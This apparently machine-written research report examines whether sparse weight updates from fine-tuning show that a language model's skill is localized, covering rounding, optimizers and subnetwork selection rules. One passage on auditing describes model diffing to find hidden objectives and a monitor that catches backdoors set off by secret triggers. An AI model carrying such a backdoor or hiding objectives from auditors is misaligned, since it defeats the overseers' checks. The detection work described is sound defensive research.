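# Whether sparse fine-tuning updates imply localized function

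## What a sparse update is, and what it would mean for a skill to be localized

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Researchers who compare the weights before and after fine-tuning often find that most stored values are unchanged, or that a small set of the changed ones accounts for nearly all of the new performance. Either finding might suggest that the new skill is located in those few weights. Whether it is located there is a question for interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings.

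### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, whose entries make up most of the model's weights. Large models have billions of weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack their matrices in layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately.

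The layers communicate through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At each position in the text, the stream is a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token, and every block adds its output to it. The stream does no processing itself. Each block takes the sum so far as its input, so a block in layer 20 works on everything the first 19 layers have added, and a changed weight in layer 3 can alter the input to every later block.

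Training sets the weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name and used a fixed reward for verifiably correct answers and zero for all others. RLVR is one form of reinforcement learning (RL); other forms take their rewards from human preferences. In all these stages, the training procedure computes the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the objective, then uses these directions to adjust the weights slightly. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

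### The update and its sparsity

Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the list of all $n$ weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the same list afterwards. The update, or weight delta, is the difference between them, with one number per weight:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Update sparsity is the share of weights that count as unchanged:

$$\text{update sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{n}$$

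*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and reports that RL changes only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights. It treats two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. A different tolerance can give a different count, so a sparsity figure means little without the rule for "unchanged".

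A sparse update can still be large in absolute terms. At 80 percent sparsity, fine-tuning changes 1.6 billion weights in a model of 8 billion. The fine-tuned model is also still dense, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out. The zeros are in $\Delta$, not in $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. A weight that fine-tuning did not change keeps its pretrained value and still takes part in the computation. In a sparse model, by contrast, most of the weights are zero, and deleting those would not change the output.

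Researchers pick out a set of weights with a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The weights marked 1 form a subnetwork. The selection criterion is the rule that fills in the mask. It may rank weights by how much they changed, by their gradient or by how much damage removing them does, or it may be an optimization procedure that learns the mask itself. A subnetwork need not be compact or have its own inputs and outputs, though the word suggests both. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined most closely, the changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix.

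The word "subnetwork" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* for networks trained from scratch. It holds that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They found these "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and training again. A winning ticket computes alone because the deleted weights are zero, whereas the subnetwork of a fine-tuning update works together with the rest of the pretrained model. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) stress this difference in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* when they distinguish their method from lottery tickets.

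### Five claims in one word

This report examines the inference that a skill is in the changed weights because few weights changed. "Skill" means the ability to perform a given task, as it does for Panigrahi and colleagues, who introduced the term "skill localization". The word "localized" covers five claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that few stored weights differ between the two models. Anyone can verify it by comparing the two weight files, without running either model.

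A claim of sufficiency goes further and concerns what the changed values can do. The test is grafting, which means copying the fine-tuned values of selected weights into the pretrained model with no further training. If $m$ is the mask and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, the grafted model is

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot \Delta$$

If this model performs about as well as the fine-tuned one, the selected values are enough to produce that performance within the pretrained network. Panigrahi and colleagues found such grafts with only a few thousand weights.

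To test whether the selected changes are necessary for the skill, we can revert those weights in the fine-tuned model to their pretrained values, which gives $\theta_{\text{ft}} - m \odot \Delta$. If the skill disappears, the fine-tuned model depended on those changes.

When the mask covers all the changed weights, both tests succeed trivially, because grafting every change rebuilds the fine-tuned model and reverting every change rebuilds the pretrained one. The tests are informative only when the mask leaves out some of the changes, and then they can disagree. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) reports a clear case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In financial chart classification, one group of attention updates recovered 81 percent of the accuracy gain when kept alone, yet reverting essentially the same group did not reduce accuracy.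 Reverting a set is the same as grafting every change outside it, so here two separate sets of changes could each supply most of the skill. The opposite disagreement arises when two changes work only in combination, because reverting either one removes the skill but grafting either one alone does not produce it.

A skill is trainable in a set of weights if the model could learn it by fine-tuning only those weights. Masked training tests this by fixing a mask and updating only the weights inside it. Success shows that those weights are enough to learn the task, but not that ordinary fine-tuning relied on them. For example, training only a model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) works well, but Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafting the biases of an ordinarily fine-tuned model onto the pretrained model does not transfer the skill. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026),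 in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, also note that the sparse subset that supports learning need not be unique. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained models successfully with random masks that barely overlap.

People usually want to conclude that function is localized, meaning that these weights, and not others of equal number, carry out the computation behind the skill. This claim is comparative, so evidence about the selected weights alone cannot establish it. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the necessary comparison in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*. They selected weights for their importance to coding and ablated them by setting them to zero. (To ablate part of a network is to remove or neutralize it to see what behaviour is lost.) They then ablated a control set of the same size,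 with similar magnitudes and no weights in common with the first. Coding ability collapsed after the first ablation but largely survived the second. This is evidence that the choice of weights matters, although it concerns the weights of the whole model and not a fine-tuning update. Testing an update calls for reverting the selected weights to their pretrained values, which removes only what fine-tuning added, whereas zeroing them also destroys whatever pretraining had stored there.

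Even a component that matters more to a skill than other components do may not be where the skill is implemented. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the weights that produce those signals are elsewhere.

### A network with two weights

A network with two weights illustrates the difference between claiming that fine-tuning changed only some weights and claiming that a skill is localized in them. The weights, $a$ and $b$, are applied in sequence, so the output is $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$. After pretraining, $a = 4$ and $b = 0.25$, so the network returns its input unchanged. The fine-tuning task is to double the input.

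The gradient for $b$ contains the factor $a$, and the gradient for $a$ contains the factor $b$, so the first training step moves $b$ sixteen times as far as $a$. With small steps, training ends close to $a = 4.02$ and $b = 0.497$, whose product is 2. If the storage format keeps only multiples of 0.25, the saved model has $a = 4$ and $b = 0.5$, and it doubles its input exactly. Only $b$ has changed in the saved model, so the update sparsity is 50 percent.

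Grafting $b$ gives the pretrained network the skill, reverting $b$ removes it, and training $b$ alone would have worked. Four of the five claims hold. But a weight of 0.5 halves its input, and the network doubles its input only because $a$ is 4. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. Changing $a$ to 8 and leaving $b$ at 0.25 would also have produced the same function. The update contains only $b$ because $b$ started smaller than $a$, which gave it the larger gradient, and the storage format erased the small change in $a$.

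Real models have billions of weights, with nonlinear steps between them, and the example doesn't show how often they behave like this. It does show that the inference is invalid as it stands, even when the results of grafting, reverting and masked training all favour it. A claim that a particular skill is localized may still be true, but it needs evidence about the alternatives.

### What rests on the inference

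Researchers already use the location of weight changes as evidence of where a skill resides. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a chess-playing language model with RL and argues that its gain in legal moves comes from reshaped weights and not from the content of its intermediate reasoning. He adds that the weight change is concentrated, with 86 percent of its energy (a measure based on squared size) in the MLP blocks. MLP blocks hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, so a large share there is weak evidence of concentration. The figure is also a claim of difference, since it describes where the weights changed.

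Sparsity has also been used to explain why RL forgets less than SFT, meaning that a model trained with RL keeps more of its earlier abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may do this by updating far fewer weights. That would make sense if the unchanged weights preserved the old abilities, but the two-weight network lost its earlier ability to return its input even though $a$ kept its value. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested sparsity against other explanations. It found that forgetting correlated with how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task, and that the sparsity vanished in a more precise number format while performance stayed the same.

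Kum and colleagues list model edits that depend on finding the right weights, including correcting a stored fact, adding a skill without damaging others, and removing an unwanted behaviour. If other weights changed by fine-tuning can support the same behaviour, reverting only the selected weights may not remove it, as happened with the CLIP charts.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes model diffing, the comparison of a fine-tuned model with its base, as a promising tool for auditors, who look for hidden objectives or undesirable behaviour in a model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) discusses a monitor that uses the main directions of each layer's update to catch backdoors, behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. On some backdoored models it stopped up to 100 percent of the triggered requests, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. The monitor does not depend on how many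 weights changed, and it can work whether or not the backdoor resides in the changed weights alone. An auditor who assumed that everything new was in those weights, and inspected only them, could miss how the behaviour depends on the rest of the model. In the two-weight network, such an auditor would see that $b$ had risen from 0.25 to 0.5 but could not tell from this what the network now does.

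## How rounding, the optimizer and the data set the count of changed weights

The claim that few stored weights differ seems the safest of the five. But a weight that training changed can still count as unchanged when the two weight files are compared, either because the change was too small for the file to record or because the comparison ignored small differences. The count therefore depends on the number format, the optimizer, the length of training and the comparison rule, as well as on what the model learned.

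### The original count

Mukherjee and colleagues worked mainly with checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that other groups had released. They compared ten models before and after RL, covering seven training algorithms. Some of these algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, score answers the model has just written, while others, including DPO and KTO, learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. Treating differences within a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ as no change, they found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged after RL, though a longer list in the appendix includes one model at 53 percent. After SFT, only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged.

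The scattered changes made up a similar share of nearly every matrix, but the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between blocks, hardly changed. If a sparse update locates a skill anywhere, it is in individual entries throughout the network rather than in a layer or block. The sparsity also didn't depend on a short run or on earlier SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from a pretrained model for about 8,000 steps, and 86 percent of its weights were unchanged.

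In a run with the algorithm PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72 percent of the weights never changed, 8 percent changed during training but ended at their original values, and 20 percent ended with new values. They described the 72 percent as untouched by training, which assumes that if a weight receives a gradient, the saved file will show a change.

### From the gradient to the saved weight

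Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested whether the sparsity begins in the gradient. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems with GRPO and found that fewer than 1 percent of gradient entries were exactly zero. RL therefore gives almost every weight a nonzero gradient at almost every step, so the sparsity must arise after the gradient is computed.

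The optimizer turns the gradient into a step. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for each weight: $m$, the average of its recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Leaving out some details, they change the weight by

$$\eta \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about $\eta$, whether the gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step cannot exceed $10\eta$ under one common setting of Adam and $1.41\eta$ under another.

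In standard mixed-precision training, the optimizer adds this step to a master copy of the weight in float32 (FP32), a 32-bit format precise enough to record nearly every step. For computation, the software casts (converts) the master copy to bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that saves memory and time. BF16 stores 7 fraction bits, which give 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two to the next. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the spacing is $2^{e-7}$, or between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size. The cast rounds to the nearest BF16 value, so the BF16 weight changes only when the master copy crosses the midpoint between two BF16 values. If the master copy starts on a BF16 value, that midpoint is half a spacing away.

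The last stage compares the two BF16 files under some rule for "unchanged". The table shows two weights at each stage for a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's main experiments. Every step is assumed to have this size and go in the same direction.

| | Weight near 0.02 | Weight near 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 spacing | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
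| Distance to the midpoint | $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Steps before the saved value changes | about 20 | 1 |
| Size of the first saved change | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| First change under a bit-for-bit comparison | counts | counts |
| First change under a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ | counts | does not count |

Rounding hides the larger weight's movement for about 20 steps, and then its saved value jumps by forty times the size of one step. The smaller weight changes immediately, but it counts as unchanged under the $10^{-5}$ tolerance until the fourth step.

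Most weights in real models resemble the larger one. In the five models, the median size was between 0.010 and 0.018, and 95 to 98 percent of the weights were above $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$, the size at which a step of $\eta$ equals 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky predicted from sizes alone that the cast would hide 95 to 98 percent of one-step changes, and they measured about 99 percent. Part of the excess comes from gradients that keep changing sign, which makes $m$ small and the step smaller than $\eta$. The start of training is a further check on the effect of step size. As the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100 percent to its lowest point, at about step 20.

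### The rule for "unchanged"

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if its old value $w$ and new value $\hat{w}$ satisfy

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 10^{-3} \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Two different BF16 values always differ by more than 1/256 (about 0.004) of the larger one. The rule therefore counts a weight as unchanged only if its two values are identical, which makes it equivalent to a bit-for-bit comparison. The fixed tolerance can miss changes in small weights. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It counts as unchanged even though it has moved by more than a hundred BF16 spacings.

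When both files are in BF16, the fixed tolerance can cause a changed weight to be counted as unchanged, but not the reverse. This happens only to weights smaller than about 0.002, because above that size the gap between adjacent BF16 values exceeds $10^{-5}$. The effect varies by model. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count in their appendix with tolerances down to $10^{-8}$, which in practice is close to a bit-for-bit comparison. For a DeepSeek mathematics model, the unchanged share falls only from 68.5 to 68.1 percent. For the model with the highest figure, Eurus 7B after KTO, it falls from 96 to 72 percent, so the original tolerance had missed changes in about a quarter of all its weights. The four models whose figures fall by more than 20 points all descend from Mistral 7B, which would make sense if that model's weights are unusually small.

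Using their own, stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged in a newer set of RL models, and 0.6 to 19 percent in three SFT models. The RL figures are lower than those from the looser rule partly because the rule changed, and partly because the models differ and some runs were much longer. Under either rule, RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT.

### One step and a whole run

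Sparsity also depends on how far apart in training the two copies of the model being compared are. Miahi and Belilovsky's 99 percent is for consecutive steps, and it falls to about 97 percent for copies 32 steps apart. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a 30-billion-weight model before and after each transfer from the training machines to the machines that generate answers. Between 99.3 and 99.4 percent of the BF16 weights were unchanged in each of five RL settings. Short intervals suit both papers, which aim to save network traffic by sending only the changed weights, but a claim about where a finished model keeps a skill must be based on the figure for the whole run, which is lower.

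The share of weights that change over a short interval does not determine the share that change over a whole run. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that 0.4 to 0.5 percent of BF16 weights changed per step in Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If each step changed a new random set of weights of that size, only about 30 percent would be unchanged after 270 steps. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained the same model at the same learning rate for about as many steps and found 91 percent unchanged, although with the $10^{-5}$ tolerance. The difference suggests that the changes fall largely on the same weights or undo one another. Hu and colleagues observed such repetition directly, finding that by the tenth transfer about three quarters of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier one. This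 can happen when a weight's master copy lies close to the midpoint between two BF16 values, so that small updates flip its BF16 value back and forth. Other master copies can move just as much without changing their BF16 values.

The count of changed weights also depends on whether successive steps point in the same direction. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. A value of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means unrelated ones. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 270 steps in the same direction move a weight $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, enough to change the saved value of any weight smaller than 0.1. When the directions are unrelated, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

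For a weight near 0.01, the rounding midpoint is $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ away. If its steps were independent and of full size, the weight would have a better than nine in ten chance of ending 270 steps with its original saved value, and about a four in ten chance after 3,000 steps. This estimate is rough because it uses a single weight size, and because a cosine similarity describes the gradient as a whole, not each entry. But it comes close to the 91 percent after 270 steps, and to the 36 to 38 percent that Zhu and colleagues measured in a different model after more than 3,000 steps. The estimate assumes no preference for any part of the network, so undirected movement and rounding are enough to produce sparsity of roughly the observed size.

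### The same training without the rounding

The same weight updates can be dense or sparse depending on the number format. Hu and colleagues compared several formats over one training interval and found that 99.5 percent of the FP32 master weights changed, but only 0.61 percent changed after the cast to BF16. The share was 2.4 percent in FP16, which has three more fraction bits than BF16, and 0.07 percent in an 8-bit format.

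When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in float32, a more precise format, the sparsity vanished while performance stayed the same. They report this in a single paragraph without separate figures, but it bears directly on localization. A model can acquire the skill with or without a sparse update, so the skill does not require sparsity.

Two papers from October 2026 complicate the finding of equal performance. Gao and Gao studied a set-up in which the optimizer updates FP32 master weights while a separate program generates the training answers with a BF16 copy. They found that at common learning rates the copy lags 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. They isolated the effect with 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. One optimizer step raised the FP32 model's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the BF16 copy was still at 0.19 after three steps.

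The gain from that first step came almost entirely from changes too small to register in BF16. Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that such changes are spread over nearly all the weights. Anyone looking for the new ability in the weights that changed in BF16 would have found a small set whose visible changes accounted for almost none of the gain.

Gao and Gao propose stochastic rounding, in which the software rounds each master weight up or down to a BF16 value at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the master weight. Ordinary rounding always takes the nearest BF16 value. They also compute the training loss on the BF16 copy. In 25 matched pairs of runs, this method did better than ordinary rounding in 18, about equally well in 6 and worse in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. They also found that under ordinary rounding the saved FP32 master can score 12 to 50 points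 below its BF16 copy. The two files then behave as different models, so an analyst has to compare the one that people run.

Rounding erases more updates when there is no master copy. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) examined the supervised fine-tuning of models that control robots. Many of the public training recipes Singh checked add each step directly to a BF16 weight, so a step below the rounding threshold is permanently lost. In the table above, the weight near 0.02 would never change, however long training continued. Singh checked the runs every 100 steps and found each time that rounding erased at least 79 percent of the updates to BF16 weights.

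Restoring the master copy raised success on object-handling tasks from 59 to 70 percent for one model and from 89 to 98 percent for another. At a learning rate ten times lower, it raised success from about 5 percent to 49 and 81 percent, although those models were undertrained. Singh also examined 40 public fine-tunes of the first model. In the matrices he sampled, a median of 22 percent of entries were bit-for-bit the same as before training. These models had learned from demonstrations, not RL, so the way software stores weights can also make part of an SFT update sparse.

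Rounding erased no weight updates in Shenfeld and colleagues' models, but it erased some in Singh's models and in many of Gao and Gao's. The training pipelines differ enough that both results can be correct. The skill did not generally depend on the sparsity in any of the three papers, and where accuracy differed, it was usually higher with the training that preserved small updates.

### The optimizer

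The choice of optimizer alone can alter the count of changed weights more than a hundredfold. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate without dividing by $\sqrt{v}$. On mathematics, AdamW left 91.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99 percent, compared with 91.1 and 99.94 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy with long answers was similar, at 69.5 percent for AdamW and 70.0 for SGD in the larger model, and 58.2 and 56.8 in the smaller one.

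Results from two intermediate optimizers show that the division by $\sqrt{v}$ accounts for the difference between AdamW and plain SGD. RMSProp, which keeps the division but drops the running average of gradients, left about 86 percent of the weights unchanged, close to AdamW's share. SGD with momentum, which keeps the running average but drops the division, matched plain SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that, for weights with small gradients, the division enlarges steps that rounding would otherwise suppress.

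The tolerance makes it doubtful that RL needs only one weight in ten thousand and that SGD finds it. The average size of a gradient entry measured in RL under AdamW was about $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$. At the SGD learning rate of 0.1, an entry of that size gives a step of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Even 270 such steps in the same direction would move a weight only about $10^{-5}$, the tolerance. If gradients under SGD are of similar size, a typical weight could hardly count as changed, whatever its role. Some small weights may also have changed in BF16 by less than the tolerance. Grafting only the counted changes onto the starting model would test whether they are enough to produce the skill, which the count does not measure.

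### Data, learning rate and run length

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that little needs to change when the training answers resemble what the model would already write. To test this, they varied both the data and the training method. SFT on the model's own answers, filtered for quality, left 91 percent of one model's weights unchanged, and a repeated version of the procedure left 69 percent unchanged in the same model. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged, much like ordinary SFT. DPO after SFT on similar data left 81 percent unchanged. Sparsity therefore tracked the data more closely than the choice between RL and SFT.

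Many RL methods penalize moving too far from the starting model's output probabilities, which might also keep weights in place. GRPO runs gave 69.8 percent with this penalty and 68.8 percent without it, so it made little difference.

The data comparison is less well controlled because it combines different models, datasets and training recipes, and the paper gives learning rates only for its masked-training runs ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ in both). RL usually runs at lower rates than SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, higher rates steadily reduced sparsity, and rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made RL unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figure. RL trains on the model's own answers at higher rates too, so training on such answers does not guarantee a sparse update.

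The number of training steps also affects how many weights change. In the PRIME run, the unchanged share declined during training and levelled off around 80 percent. Zhu and colleagues examined five RL models with the same starting point. The two with the longest training had the fewest unchanged weights, 36 and 38 percent, against 46 to 54 percent for the other three. The runs also differed in data and method, so training length may not be the only cause.

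Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO runs suggest that the share of unchanged weights is sensitive to such details. DPO left 81 percent of the weights unchanged in the released version of one Tulu model, but only 63 percent when they trained from the same starting model with a batch size of 32. The drop may be due to the smaller batch, which means more steps for the same amount of data. The share rose to 85 percent when they replaced the original data with mathematics answers, but changing the dataset can also change the number of steps.

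The data may still have its own effect, probably through the direction of the steps. Answers from an outside source can pull the model the same way at every step, so that small moves add up past the rounding threshold, whereas a model's own answers change as it learns. Smaller gradients, which the argument that "little needs to change" might suggest, probably don't explain the effect alone, because Adam's division largely removes the gradient's size. The cosine similarities of 0.997 and −0.007 fit the explanation based on direction, and if it is right, the earlier estimate implies that SFT would give a dense update even at RL's learning rate. An experiment to isolate the data's effect would have to vary only the source of the answers and keep the model, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and storage format fixed.

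### Rounding as cause or as amplifier

Researchers now largely agree that rounding produces the zeros in the update. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues themselves write that gradients would very probably not be sparse at unlimited precision, and they attribute the sparsity to rounding, which suppresses small updates. This explanation replaces the earlier view that training left those weights untouched. Researchers still disagree about whether the pattern of changes that survives rounding reveals anything about the training.

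Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky also point to the learning rate. They explain that BF16 sets the thresholds updates must exceed to change weights, and that RL needs small steps for stability, which keeps most updates below those thresholds. Zhu and colleagues regard rounding as an amplifier. They think a pretrained model steers RL toward particular weights and BF16 hides the smaller changes elsewhere, which makes a real bias look like sparsity.

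They argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation because the training software keeps the optimizer's running averages and gradient sums in float32. This alone is not decisive, since Miahi and Belilovsky also trained with FP32 master weights and still found more than 99.4 percent of the BF16 values unchanged from one step to the next. The argument is stronger over a whole run. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 3,000 full steps in a consistent direction would change the saved value of every weight smaller than 1. If a third of the weights are unchanged after such a run, their steps must have been very small or must have cancelled, which is due to the training and not the number format. However, this shows only that these weights had little net movement, not that training selected the others.

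Zhu and colleagues' evidence for selection is that the changed positions overlap less than chance with what they call principal weights and more than chance with the smallest weights. Principal weights are the positions with the largest values in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Rounding alone would produce the high overlap with small weights, because small weights have finer BF16 spacing. It could also produce the low overlap with principal weights if those tend to be large. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap with that set fell further, as it would if weight size were the reason.

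In another test, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the attention weights in two layers of a model without altering what the layers compute, then trained the model. In those two layers, the positions of the changed weights overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while in other layers the overlap remained above chance. They take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained matrices guides the updates. But the rearrangement also moved small and large weights to new positions, so the overlap would also disappear if the BF16 threshold decides which changes become visible.

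DeepSeek-R1-Zero is harder to explain by undirected movement. By the earlier rough estimate, a weight near 0.01 would have less than a one in three chance of keeping its saved value through 8,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, yet 86 percent of the model's weights were unchanged. A lower learning rate, larger weights, smaller steps or a real preference for particular weights could explain the difference. Researchers could test for a preference by comparing how far the FP32 master weights move for weights of equal size inside and outside the principal set. If both groups move equally far, the selection comes from the number format. If the principal weights move less, the preference is real. That would show which weights training tends to move, but not that those weights carry the skill.

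## How the selection rule decides which subnetwork is found

Knowing which weights fine-tuning changed doesn't identify which changes produce the skill, so researchers need a selection criterion to find a smaller set that might. The four common criteria measure different things, and they can select masks that share few weights when applied to the same update.

### Size of change

The criterion that takes the least compute ranks each weight $i$ by $|\Delta_i|$, the distance fine-tuning moved it. This takes one subtraction per weight and doesn't require data or running the model.

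*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) shows, for a single matrix, why the distance a weight moves is a poor guide to the effect of moving it. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, changing the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\delta$ changes the output $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$. The effect therefore depends on how large the input $x_j$ usually is and how strongly later layers respond to $y_i$. A weight whose input is nearly always close to zero can move a long way with no visible effect.

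Dividing each weight's change by its starting value gives a different ranking. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) ranks weights by $|\Delta_i| / |\theta_{\text{pre},i}|$ and reports a case in which the top 1 percent hold 70.59 percent of the total relative change. This concentration may partly reflect small starting values, because weights that start near zero tend to have large ratios even when they change little. If two weights both move by 0.0001, one from 0.01 and the other from 0.00001, the relative change of the second is a thousand times larger.

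Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, tested size of change as a rule for selecting whole layers. For six pairs of base and reasoning-trained models, they measured how far each layer's weights had moved and how far its activations had shifted in relation to the rest of the network. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a median rank correlation of −0.014. They then copied blocks of neighbouring layers from the reasoning models into instruction-tuned models of the same architecture. Blocks selected by the shift in activations raised accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 3.2 to 5.1 points on average. In all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, these blocks did better than equally wide blocks placed at the largest weight changes. This is evidence against selecting layers by size of change, but it isn't evidence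 for a tiny subnetwork, because the blocks covered 15 to 35 percent of the layers.

### Gradient scores

A gradient score estimates what reverting a weight would do without actually reverting it. Let $L$ be the loss on the task (lower is better), $g_i$ its gradient for weight $i$, and $h_i$ its curvature in that direction. Reverting weight $i$ in the fine-tuned model changes the loss by approximately

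$$-g_i \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} h_i \Delta_i^2$$

The first-order score keeps only the first term and ranks weights by $|g_i \Delta_i|$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all weights, so this score takes only slightly more compute than ranking by size of change. Researchers use the same product to rank neurons. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a neuron scores highly if its activation differs between two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. For a weight update, the difference is $\Delta_i$ and the sensitivity is $g_i$.

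The result depends on where the gradient is computed. Near the end of successful training the average gradient is close to zero, so the first-order score can be tiny even for a weight that would raise the loss a lot if reverted. The gradient is larger at the pretrained model, but there it only approximates the effect of a small step away from that model. Integrated gradients refines the score by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two models.

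Fisher information avoids the problem of vanishing averages by squaring each example's gradient before averaging:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[g_i^2\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer. According to *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025), the score measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weight moves slightly. For a small movement $\delta$, the change is about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i \delta^2$. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) distinguishes this version, which squares each example's gradient before averaging, from one that averages the gradients in each small batch before squaring. In the batch version, gradients with opposite signs partly cancel.

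$F_i$ measures how sensitive the model is to a weight, and its formula does not include $\Delta_i$. It can therefore select weights that fine-tuning hardly moved, and researchers can compute it before fine-tuning begins. The FISH mask keeps the weights with the highest $F_i$. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested this mask on a fine-tuned language model, BERT-Large, by keeping the fine-tuned values of half the weights and resetting the rest. Across nine language tasks, ranking the weights by the average squared gradient that the optimizer already stores gave almost the same performance as ranking them by $F_i$. In Adam this average is $v$, so an approximate Fisher score requires no extra computation. Because Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, there is little reason to expect the most sensitive weights to have moved the most.

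### The effect of reverting

Instead of estimating the effect of a reversion, we can measure it. If $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the score is

$$a_i = L(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \Delta_i e_i) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}})$$

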